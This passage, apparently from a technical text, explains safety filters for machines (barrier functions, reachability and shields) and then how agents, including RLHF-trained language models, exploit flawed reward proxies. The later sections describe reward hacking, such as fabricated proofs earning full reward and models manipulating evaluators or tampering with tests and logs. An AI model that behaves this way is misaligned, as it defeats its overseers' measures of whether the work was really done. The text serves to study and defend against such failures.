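where α is a positive number chosen by the designer. (More generally, the right-hand side can be any function of *h* that is zero at the edge and becomes steadily more negative further inside.) If the controller always takes such an action, then after *t* seconds *h* is still at least e^(−α*t*) times its starting value. It may keep shrinking, but it never drops below zero, so the system never leaves the set.

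For the car, take *h* = *d* − *v*²/10. Since *d* shrinks at the rate *v* and *v* changes at the rate *a*,

d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *va*/5,

and the condition becomes

*a* ≤ −5 + 5α*h*/*v*.

At 20 m/s and 50 metres, *h* is 10. With α = 1 per second, the right-hand side is −5 + 50/20 = −2.5, so the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder. At the edge of the set, where *h* is zero, the condition requires full braking for any α.

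Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, adopted this condition because earlier ones were too strict. Some of these did not allow *h* to fall at all, so the car would have to brake fully from any distance, since anything less makes *h* fall. Nagumo's theorem, a classical result, requires only that *h* not be falling at the edge. That is enough for safety, but *Characterizing Safety* (2019) explains that a controller built on it may change its action abruptly at the edge and be sensitive to errors in the model and the sensors. For example, a car that starts braking only at exactly 40 metres depends heavily on the accuracy of its radar.

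The condition says which actions are acceptable, and the controller still has to choose one. Suppose a driver or a neural network proposes an acceleration *a*ₚ. The controller then solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (*a* − *a*ₚ)²  subject to  d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*  and the limits on *a*.

This is a quadratic programme, meaning that it minimises a squared quantity under constraints that are linear in the action. The result is the acceptable action closest to the proposed one. If the driver at 50 metres is coasting, the controller brakes at 2.5 m/s², but if the driver is already braking at 3 m/s², the controller changes nothing. Computers can solve such problems quickly, and Ames and colleagues report that controllers of this type have run on walking robots and scale-model cars at 200 to 1,000 updates a second.

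Ames and colleagues used a quadratic programme for adaptive cruise control. In their simulation, a car with a desired speed of 22 m/s came up behind one travelling at 10 m/s. They combined a score with a safe set by treating the desired speed as a soft goal, which the programme could miss for a penalty, and the distance to the car in front as a hard constraint. The car drove at its desired speed while the road was clear and slowed to match the other car when it had to.

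### Choosing α

A larger α lets the car get closer to the wall before the controller intervenes, as these figures for a car at 20 m/s show:

| α (per second) | Distance at which a coasting driver must start to brake | Least braking at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 m | 3.75 m/s² |
| 1 | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2 | 50 m | none |
| 10 | 42 m | none |

With α = 1, if a driver tries to keep going at 20 m/s, the brakes come on gently 60 metres from the wall, and the deceleration rises to about 4 m/s² over the next two seconds. With a very large α, the same driver continues at 20 m/s for one more second and then gets full braking all at once. The car stops short of the wall in both cases. The very large α gives the driver more freedom but no room for error, while α = 1 makes the driver slow down early even when there is a good reason to approach the wall quickly.

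The set is the same for every α, because *h* and *V* are both *d* − *v*²/10. This barrier function therefore covers the whole viability kernel. Many valid barrier functions cover less. For example, *h* = *d* − *v*²/5 assumes braking at half strength.

The smaller set has an advantage when the model is slightly wrong. Suppose something the model leaves out makes *h* fall up to 1 m/s faster than calculated. With α = 1, *h* can then sink to −1 but no further, provided the controller can still satisfy the condition when *h* is negative. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves a general result of this kind, in which a disturbed system stays inside a somewhat enlarged set. With *h* = *d* − *v*²/10, which covers the whole kernel, the controller cannot satisfy the condition once *h* is negative, because that requires braking harder than the car's maximum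 of 5 m/s². The cautious barrier function keeps half of the braking in reserve, so the car can recover.

Large model errors remove the guarantee entirely. If worn brakes can deliver only 4 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop. With exactly 50 metres left, it must brake as hard as it can, but the controller still assumes 5 m/s² is available and requires only 2.5 m/s², so the car crashes. The value function fails in the same way because it relies on the same model.

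The barrier guarantee also requires the controller to check the condition often enough. With α = 2, coasting at 50 metres and 20 m/s is acceptable at that instant. If the controller next checks a full second later, the car will be at 30 metres, where no action can keep it safe. At 200 checks a second, the car moves only ten centimetres between checks. Hsu and colleagues similarly warn that calculations done in time steps can miss a failure between two steps.

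### Why barrier functions are hard to find

Few formulas for *h* are valid. The obvious choice for the car, its distance *d* from the wall, doesn't work because the rate of change of *d* is −*v*, which doesn't contain *a*, so the pedals can't affect it at that instant. By the time the condition fails, it may be too late to brake. A valid formula has to account for speed, and how much it does so depends on how hard the car can brake.

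Much of the difficulty in finding a barrier function comes from limits on the actions. Ames and colleagues first designed their cruise control without any limit on braking, and the simulated car braked too hard for a comfortable ride. They then derived a barrier function for a car that brakes at no more than a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. Even for two cars on a straight road, the formula has several cases, depending on which car can brake harder and how fast each is going. For lane keeping, they found a barrier function with the same form as *d* − *v*²/10, with the room left before the edge of the lane in place of *d* and the car's sideways speed in place of *v*. They left open the general problem of finding barrier functions when actions are limited.

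A system can have many barrier functions, or none that anyone has found, and there is no standard procedure for producing one. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, note that designing a valid barrier function is often as hard as finding an optimal controller. Reachability analysis avoids this problem in principle, because the margin and the dynamics determine *V* completely. Hirsch, Fisac and Herbert (2025), in *Viscosity CBFs*, call it constructive for this reason.

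Computers can do some of the searching. One method looks for a polynomial *h* and proves the condition by rewriting it as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. According to Chen and colleagues, this calculation grows rapidly with the number of variables and the degree of the polynomial. Another method trains a neural network to satisfy the condition, but training checks only sampled states. Since a single bad state can let the system leave the set, the network needs a separate proof that the condition also holds between the samples.

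A more recent method, Poisson safety functions (2025), starts with a local map of obstacles and solves Poisson's equation, which physicists use to describe electric and gravitational fields. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, explain that the resulting smooth function works unchanged as a barrier function for machines that can set their velocity instantly. The car takes time to slow down, so the function would need further work before it could serve as a barrier function for the car.

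### Using the value function as a barrier

If *V* is available, even approximately, a designer may be able to use it as *h* instead of inventing one. By the safety Bellman equation, *V*(*s*) never exceeds the value of the state that the best action leads to. At least one action therefore keeps *V* from falling, and so satisfies any limit on how fast *V* may fall. Full braking is such an action for the car, since it leaves *d* − *v*²/10 unchanged until the car stops.

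One obstacle was that the standard definition requires *h* to be smooth, while value functions often have kinks. Hirsch and colleagues give the example of a system that must stay between −1 and 1. Its distance to the nearer limit is 1 − |*x*|, which has a kink at the midpoint, where the nearer limit changes. They extend the definition to include such functions and prove that the extended class contains exactly the continuous functions that provide the barrier guarantee. They also prove that these functions are the same as the value functions of a modified reachability problem, in which later margins count for more instead of less. The larger of two barrier functions is therefore also a barrier function, so an engineer can merge safe sets found in different ways.

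A quadratic programme also needs the dynamics, to work out how each action would change *h*. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement with a learned function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which gives the smallest margin the system will have if it takes action *a* now and acts as safely as it can afterwards. The controller can compare *Q* for different actions without knowing the equations of motion. In a test with 83 people in a racing simulator, drivers were safer and more satisfied with the controller's help than without it. They also felt more in control and more comfortable than with a conventional filter, which did nothing until *V* reached zero and then took over completely.

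Later work by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues adds a disturbance that opposes the controller. They prove that the solution of the Isaacs equation is a valid barrier function for the largest set that can be kept safe against every allowed disturbance. They approximate this solution by training a controller and an adversary against each other. Their first test was to keep a pendulum within 60 degrees of upright. A barrier function from earlier work was no longer valid once the motor's strength was limited, and a valid one derived by hand covered a much smaller set than necessary. The learned function covered nearly all of the set found by a grid calculation. All three functions, including the invalid one, kept the pendulum up in all 20 simulated runs, so success in a few runs is poor evidence that a barrier function is valid.

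In their second test, an adversary pushed the body of a simulated four-legged robot, which had 36 state variables, with forces of up to 50 newtons. With its ordinary walking policy alone, the robot stayed up in 16 per cent of 50 runs. A filter that intervened only at the last moment raised this to 38 per cent, and the learned barrier raised it to 100 per cent. Oh and colleagues attribute the difference partly to errors in the learned values. If the estimated edge of the safe set is slightly too optimistic, a filter that waits until the robot reaches it has no margin for error, whereas the barrier starts to slow the approach earlier.

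The comparison somewhat favours the barrier, because it used the same learned adversary that then attacked the robot. The proof also applies to the exact solution of the Isaacs equation, but the robot used a neural network's approximation. For the network, Oh and colleagues prove only a local result, covering adversaries similar to the one used in training, and they recommend checking the finished controller separately.

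## Shields and safety filters that override unsafe actions

A value function or a barrier function can show that an action is unsafe, but something still has to stop the machine from taking it. For the barrier function, a quadratic programme did this by moving the driver's command to the nearest acceptable one. Computer scientists who prove programs correct developed a similar device, called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted it to learning agents. The designer computes the shield in advance from a finite model of the environment and a safety rule written in logic. The shield needs only the situation and the available actions, so the agent can be a neural network that nobody understands.

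### Solving a small grid

The road is divided into cells, with *g* empty cells between the car and the wall. The car's speed is 0, 1 or 2. At each step the controller changes the speed by at most 1, and the car then moves as many cells as its new speed. As before, touching the wall counts as safe, so the failure set is every state where *g* is negative. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, the safety rule is G(*g* ≥ 0), where G means "always".

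Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game. The controller picks an action, the environment picks any outcome the model allows, and the controller wins if the rule holds forever. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the controller can win whatever the environment does. This set is the viability kernel of the finite model.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to find this region by working backwards. The algorithm resembles Saint-Pierre's, except that each pass marks every state from which the environment can force the system into failure or into a state already marked. On a dry grid the environment has no choices, and the work is short:

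- At speed 0 or 1, the car can choose speed 0 and stay where it is, so these states are safe at any gap from 0 up.
- At speed 2, the car can slow only to 1, so it has to move at least one more cell. With *g* = 0 it hits the wall, and the algorithm marks this state.
- At speed 2 with *g* ≥ 1, the car can slow to 1, move one cell and then stop. These states are safe, and the next pass marks nothing new.

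The shield allows an action only if it leads to a state in the winning region. Moving at speed 2 uses up two cells and leaves the car at speed 2, so it then needs at least one more cell in front of it. The shield must therefore forbid speed 2 unless *g* is at least 3. Speed 1 needs a gap of at least 1. A check that looked only one step ahead would allow speed 2 with a gap of 2, because the car would end the step touching the wall without having hit it.

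A pre-emptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranking, and the shield then takes the highest-ranked safe action. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields always leave at least one action available. They also prove that a shield blocks an action only when allowing it could let some environment consistent with the model cause a violation that the shield could no longer prevent.

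Like the guarantees of reachability analysis, these proofs cover only behaviour that the model allows. Könighofer and colleagues add that a shield can keep the system out of states labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system recognises the obstacle. Current methods can handle models with billions of states, partly because designers can leave out features that don't affect safety, such as the destination.

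### Rules about sequences of events

A safety rule can also depend on what happened earlier. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither run dry nor overflow. To limit wear, its inlet valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second whether the valve is open or closed.

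The water level alone doesn't show whether the valve has just moved, so the algorithm adds a small automaton that tracks this. Each state of the game then consists of the water level and the valve's recent history, which turns the rule about sequences into an ordinary failure set. The game has 602 states. Its solution prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also prevents an open valve from closing when the level is below 4 litres, because three seconds without inflow could drain 3 litres.

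Rules of this kind can forbid only things that show up in finite time. They cannot require that a drone eventually arrives, because no finite flight proves that it never will. A shield can at most stop the drone from draining its battery so far that arrival becomes impossible.

### Monitor, fallback policy and intervention

Shields, reachability analysis and barrier functions share a structure, which Hsu and colleagues divide into three parts. The *fallback policy* is a known way of staying safe, such as full braking. The *monitor* approves a proposed action only if the fallback policy could keep the system safe afterwards, whichever state the action leads to. The *intervention scheme* determines what the system does when the monitor rejects an action.

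If the system starts in a state where the fallback policy works, a filter that switches to that policy after every rejection will keep the system from ever failing, no matter what the agent proposes. If the monitor approves the agent's action, the fallback policy will still work in the next state. If the monitor rejects it, the filter uses the fallback policy, which already works and will continue to work. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the fallback policy is always available, even if the filter never has to use it.

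| Method | The monitor approves an action if | Fallback policy | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | *V* is at least 0 in the next state, even under the worst disturbance | the action with the highest worst-case *V* | switch to the fallback |
| Barrier function | *h* ≥ 0 and d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h* | the action that raises *h* fastest | use the nearest acceptable action |
| Shield | every possible next state is in the winning region | a fixed safe action for each state | substitute a safe action |
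| Simulation | the action, followed by the fallback, brings the system safely to rest | for example, full braking | switch to the fallback |

A pre-emptive shield makes the same check before the agent chooses an action. For rules in temporal logic, *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) defines the failure set as the histories after which the rule can no longer hold. It proves that a suitable value function is a valid monitor for this set.

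Bajcsy and Fisac stress that the guarantee holds for any fallback policy, provided the monitor correctly predicts whether that policy will work. A poor fallback policy makes the filter restrictive instead of unsafe. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 60 metres of clear road to coast for another second if the filter relies on full braking, but 100 metres if it relies on half-strength braking.

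A filter can work without a complete map. Hsu and colleagues describe a robot that enters an unfamiliar building where nothing else moves. The robot treats space as free only after seeing that it is empty, and rejects any movement that would leave it unable to stop within the free space. New observations can only add to this space, so braking remains safe. In practice, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a filter also needs up-to-date estimates of the state, enough time to switch, and a fallback for when its optimisation finds no solution.

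### Accepting some risk

A shield that plans for the worst case may allow very few actions. Suppose the grid is icy and, in the model, the ice can cancel any attempt to slow down. In the worst case, it cancels every attempt, and a moving car eventually reaches the wall. The winning region then shrinks to the states in which the car is stationary, so the shield never lets it move.

A probabilistic shield uses the likelihood of each outcome instead. Könighofer and colleagues define an action as safe if the lowest achievable probability of failure after taking it, usually over a limited number of steps, is at most a threshold ε. Suppose the ice cancels one braking attempt in ten. A car that moves at speed 1 from a gap of *g* cells then crashes only if *g* attempts fail in a row, which has probability 0.1 to the power *g*. With ε at 5 per cent, the shield allows speed 1 from a gap of 2, where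 the risk is 1 per cent, and speed 2 from a gap of 5, where it is about 2 per cent. At a gap of 4, the risk of moving at speed 2 is about 11 per cent, so the shield blocks it.

The threshold limits the risk looking forward from each step, but it neither rules out failure nor limits the total risk. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must keep its chance of failure below 10 per cent over four steps. At each step it can take a harmless action or one that fails 10 per cent of the time. The shield always allows the risky action, because the agent could choose the harmless one from then on. An agent that takes the risky action all four times has a 34 per cent chance of failing.

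The shield could track the risks the agent has already taken, but such policies are hard to compute and tend to be cautious, since they restrict the agent because of dangers it has already survived. Forbidding the risky action altogether works in this example, but in general it can leave the agent with no allowed actions.

Bad luck can also take the system out of the winning region. If the icy car has a gap of 1 at speed 1 and its attempt to stop fails, it ends up touching the wall, still at speed 1. Its next attempt has a 10 per cent chance of failing, so no action meets the 5 per cent threshold. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a separate rule for these cases, such as taking the least risky action available.

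### What filtering costs

A filter does not have to make a machine worse at its task, though engineers often assume it does. On the dry grid, a car that starts at rest ten cells from the wall can reach it in six steps under the shield, moving 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1 cells, and it could not get there faster without the shield. A more cautious filter that banned speed 2 would also be safe, but the trip would take ten steps.

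Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove a general version of this. They define a *perfect* filter as one that always outputs a safe action and never changes an action that is already safe, where "safe" means certain to keep the system in the viability kernel. Write φ(*s*, *a*) for the action the filter passes on when the agent proposes *a* in state *s*. With *U* for the best score achievable from a state and *s*′ for the next state, the agent's problem under the filter is

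*U*(*s*) = max over all *a* of { *r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ E[*U*(*s*′)] }.

As *a* ranges over all actions, φ(*s*, *a*) ranges over exactly the safe ones, so the maximum is the same as if the agent had chosen only among the safe actions. A learning algorithm that converges without the filter also converges with it, and in the limit its score equals that of the best policy that never fails.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that training starts inside the kernel, and that the dynamics and rewards don't change over time. It also compares the agent only with other safe policies, so the agent still loses any score it could gain only by taking risks. Könighofer and colleagues measured this loss with a simulated delivery drone in gusty wind. With ε at zero, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building and earned less reward than with ε at 3 or 5 per cent, which let it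 fly between the buildings. Drones that were allowed a small risk also learned faster and scored higher than one with no shield.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal or drive around a circle. One filter used a learned value function. The other simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and approved the action only if the robot came almost to rest. Over five training runs on each task, the robot committed no safety violations with the simulating filter. It committed some with the learned filter, but fewer than with two standard methods that had no filter. With either filter, its final score matched or exceeded its score under those two methods. A real robot would be a harder test, since a simulation can predict a simulated robot without modelling error.

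Alshiekh and colleagues also found that shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in a set of simulated tasks. In one, a car learning to drive around a block never crashed with a shield but was still crashing at the end of training without one. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a shield can slow learning, because an agent that never encounters a dangerous state may learn less about its task.

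Even a perfect filter can make a machine behave badly if the agent keeps proposing actions that the filter overrides. Hsu and colleagues describe how control can switch rapidly back and forth between the agent and the fallback policy at the edge of the safe set. In tests on a four-legged robot, a filter that intervened only at the last moment often kept the robot from making much progress. One remedy is to train the agent to anticipate the filter.

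An agent trained with a filter may still be unsafe without it. If the agent receives the ordinary reward for the shield's substitute action, training does not discourage it from proposing unsafe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalising these proposals, but note that the final policy may still make some. In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training.

### Why refusing is not enough

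Many safeguards for language models detect and block dangerous outputs without replacing them. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) object that blocking can itself cause harm. For example, if an AI system driving a car at high speed towards an obstacle refuses to steer, the car crashes.

Suppose the car on the grid has a gap of 2 and a speed of 2, and the agent proposes to keep that speed. If the filter only refuses the proposal, the car continues at speed 2 anyway. The filter also needs a fallback policy that supplies the command to slow to 1.

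A filter that only refuses actions can be described as having a fallback policy of doing nothing. It can guarantee safety only if its monitor rejects every action that leads to a state where doing nothing is unsafe. For the car, that means rejecting every action that would set it moving. Refusal works better in an example from Pandya and colleagues, where a shopping assistant must keep its user's bank balance above a month's living costs, because declining a purchase usually leaves the balance unchanged. But if a subscription renewal is about to take the balance below that limit, the assistant has to cancel the subscription.

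## Scores and how capable agents exploit their errors

A safety filter rules out actions, but it doesn't choose among the ones it allows. Most designers leave that choice to a score. Write *J*(π) for the score of a policy π, which is still the expected discounted sum of its rewards. Grouping these rewards by where the agent earns them gives

*J*(π) = sum over all *s* and *a* of *R*(*s*, *a*) × *F*(*s*, *a*),

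where *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *F*(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of times the policy does so, with later visits discounted as before.

Because *J* is a single number, it can rank all policies. In the fishery, a fixed catch of 60 tonnes and a rule that settles at 100 tonnes can both be viable, so ranking the second higher requires a score. A score also settles trade-offs, such as how much delay a smoother ride is worth. Scores suit learning algorithms, which improve a policy in many small steps, because a score can show that a bad policy has become slightly better even when its label hasn't changed from "unsafe" to "safe".

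Designers who can't write a reward down can have a machine learn one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers. A neural network called a reward model then learns to give each answer a number *r*, so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, A should win 73 per cent of comparisons between them. Training then steers the chatbot towards high-scoring answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this scoring as lossy compression. The score combines truthfulness, tone and safety into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same reward.

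### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of Goodharting. *Regressional* Goodharting happens because selecting for a high proxy also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players tend to be better, but the tallest is probably not as good as his height suggests. In the simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus independent noise. If the goal and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate who is 4 points above average on the proxy is expected to be only 2 points above average on the goal.

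In this model, selecting harder still improves the goal, but by less than the proxy rises. This result depends on the noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough, because the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the candidates with the very highest proxies, those with higher proxies tend to be worse on the goal.

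*Extremal* Goodharting occurs when optimisation leads to situations unlike those in which the proxy was reliable. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds above their design limit. A rule linking the gauges' readings to storm damage can be accurate in ordinary weather but wrong in the worst storms.

In *causal* Goodharting, someone changes the proxy by a route that doesn't affect the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises the measure of learning without teaching them anything. *Adversarial* Goodharting involves another agent with its own aims. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

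### When two rewards disagree

A proxy that is wrong about some outcomes may still rank policies in the right order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

*J*_true(π) < *J*_true(π′)  and  *J*_proxy(π) > *J*_proxy(π′).

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the robot will rank cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two clean. If the proxy leaves out only the kitchen, no such reversal is possible as long as the robot can't partly clean a room.

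The problem returns if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The proxy that leaves out the kitchen gives them 1 and 0.9 points, but they are worth 1 and 1.9 to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are available, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. This is because *J* is a weighted sum of the visit counts *F*, so each reward function defines a direction of improvement in the space of visit counts. If two rewards define different directions, some small change of policy raises the score under one and lowers it under the other. But if the list of policies is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that neither ranks them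 exactly as the true reward does nor treats them all as equal.

Simplifying a reward to "good enough" and "not good enough" doesn't help, because an agent that maximises the simplified reward can still choose the worse option. Suppose places A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0.1, and the proxy gives A and B 1 and C 0. Staying in B earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.4. Choosing between A and C by coin toss earns, on average, a proxy reward of only 0.5 but a true reward of 0.55.

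Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because a single pair of wrongly ranked policies makes a proxy hackable even if no training process would find them. In earlier experiments that they cite, optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less demanding test, which starts from a base policy such as ordinary human driving. A proxy must be correlated with the true reward under that policy, and it counts as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

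### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can optimise a proxy reward before the true reward starts to fall. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels to serve as proxies, and optimised language models of the GPT-3 generation against them.

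One method of optimisation was best-of-*n*, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it rates highest. The other was reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method moved the model from its starting point by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold reward followed two simple formulas:

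best-of-*n*:  *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning:  *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α and β are positive numbers fitted to the data, and both formulas describe a rise followed by a fall. With best-of-*n*, the gold reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage. However, a larger language model exploited the reward model no more than a smaller one, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

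Gao and colleagues used models that were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could. Wang and colleagues now treat manipulating the evaluator and tampering with tests or logs as separate classes of reward hacking.

Later work has also shown that the true reward can follow patterns other than a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always wrong by the same amount. This proxy still ranks all answers correctly, so more selection never lowers the true reward. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which the true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

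More comparison data raises the peak gold reward, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the peak were exactly proportional to this quantity, this 500-fold increase in data would raise it by only 40 per cent. A plain logarithm fits the results almost as well, so the exact formula remains uncertain.

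### How many bits a safe proxy needs

These experiments tested particular proxies. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about the true reward any proxy must contain for a very capable agent to maximise that proxy safely. They study *consequentialist* rewards, which depend only on the outcome and not on the actions that led to it.

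In their model, an environment assigns each policy a probability distribution over outcomes, and each outcome has a true reward between −1 and 1. The designer knows the true reward but not the environment, and has to fix the proxy reward in advance. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others that have no information about what the designer wants. The first agent's policy is also chosen without information about the environment. For example, a humanoid robot with random controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second agent is highly capable and maximises an arbitrary reward, so it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its average true reward falls below a threshold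 *T*, set between the average true rewards of these two agents.

To reach the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

bits ≥ (1/*p*) × D(*T* ‖ *b*).

The baseline *b* is the average true reward from maximising the best arbitrary reward, plus half its standard deviation. The *attainability* *p* is the probability that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. (If outcomes differ in attainability, *p* is the highest value.) The function D is the KL divergence between two biased coins:

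D(*T* ‖ *b*) = *T* log₂(*T*/*b*) + (1 − *T*) log₂((1 − *T*)/(1 − *b*)).

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, D is 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

The paper's simplest case shows why the two factors multiply. Every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose that 1 per cent are safe and that the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent knows which one and picks the outcome in it with the highest proxy reward. The designer doesn't know, so the proxy must put a safe outcome at the top of every group. Without information, it would do so 1 per cent of the time. Raising that to 50 per cent takes at least 2.33 bits per group, or 2.33 million bits in total.

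In this case, the true reward only divides outcomes into safe and unsafe, so the designer has no finer gradations to get wrong, but the bound still applies. A learned boundary can therefore fail in the same way as a score if the agent searches for whatever the boundary rates as safest.

The 2.3 million bits amount to about 290 kilobytes, the size of a small photograph. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so a designer relying on comparisons alone would need at least 23 times as many as Gao and colleagues generated. A language model's training text is vastly larger and contains a great deal about what people want, but that information helps only if it is built into the proxy.

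The bound becomes impractically large if attainability is much lower, reaching 2.3 billion bits at an attainability of one in a billion. Lowering the baseline from 0.01 to one in a million has a smaller effect, raising the bound from 2.3 million to 9 million bits. Marklund and colleagues consider a coding agent that runs software for years, where each outcome is a complete record of the agent's prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of outcomes. But a complete description is needed only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. The formula would require a terabyte per outcome only if the chance that a random outcome is safe were about one in 2 to the power of eight trillion.

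### Generalising from one outcome to another

The bound assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. Real preferences aren't independent in this way, since someone who doesn't want a blackout on Monday doesn't want one on Tuesday either.

Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes are grouped into known cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, but different cells are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the probability that a capable agent can reach some outcome in a given cell. They argue that this may not help much, because if similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same circumstances, a cell is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it.

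Under the opposite assumption, that outcomes are attainable independently of each other, the bound is much lower. If each cell contains a thousand outcomes, each attainable one time in a million, the cell is attainable about one time in a thousand, and the bound drops from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. With ten million outcomes per cell, some outcome in the cell is almost always attainable, and the bound drops to about 2.3 bits.

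Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the requirement. "The car stops before the wall" describes a very large cell that a good driver can reach from any state in the viability kernel, so very little information is needed under the theorem. "The power grid is run the way its customers would want" may cover many small cells that depend on circumstances nobody has thought of. The theorem is a strong argument against fixed proxies for requirements like the second, but a weak one against a proxy for a failure that people can describe in a sentence.

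The model also assumes that the agent knows its environment exactly and maximises the proxy. Marklund and colleagues note that a language model isn't explicitly maximising anything once its training has ended, and they leave open when such a system is safe. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out that training never produces a perfect maximiser of its objective, because data, computation and network size are limited. They see this as a problem, because the trained system then departs from what the designer wanted even if the objective was perfect.

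### A moderate amount of optimisation

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a poor proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. Start with the policies that look best without any information, choose among them at random, and then shift the probabilities towards those with a higher expected proxy reward *f*(π):

*P*(π) is proportional to *P*₀(π) × e^(λ*f*(π)).

When λ is zero, the proxy has no influence, and as λ grows, the agent comes closer to maximising it. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law: for any budget of information, however small, there is a proxy within the budget and a positive λ that give a higher average true reward than having no information. An agent limited in this way can do better than both the helpless robot and the unrestrained maximiser.

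The proof uses a proxy made of a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus independent noise. For small λ, the average true reward rises in proportion to λ and to how much the starting policies differ in true value, so there is no gain if they are all equally good. The theorem guarantees that a suitable λ exists, but it does not identify that λ or guarantee a large gain.

### Defences and their limits

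The most common defence applies the same idea, by keeping the trained policy close to a base policy that people already consider acceptable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the objective then becomes

expected proxy reward − β × KL(trained policy ‖ base policy),

where β now stands for the weight of the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that in their experiments the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the base policy, the gold reward was no higher with the penalty than without it, though they cautioned that this might depend on the training settings. They also warned that distance is an imperfect measure of how hard a policy has been optimised, because a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially.

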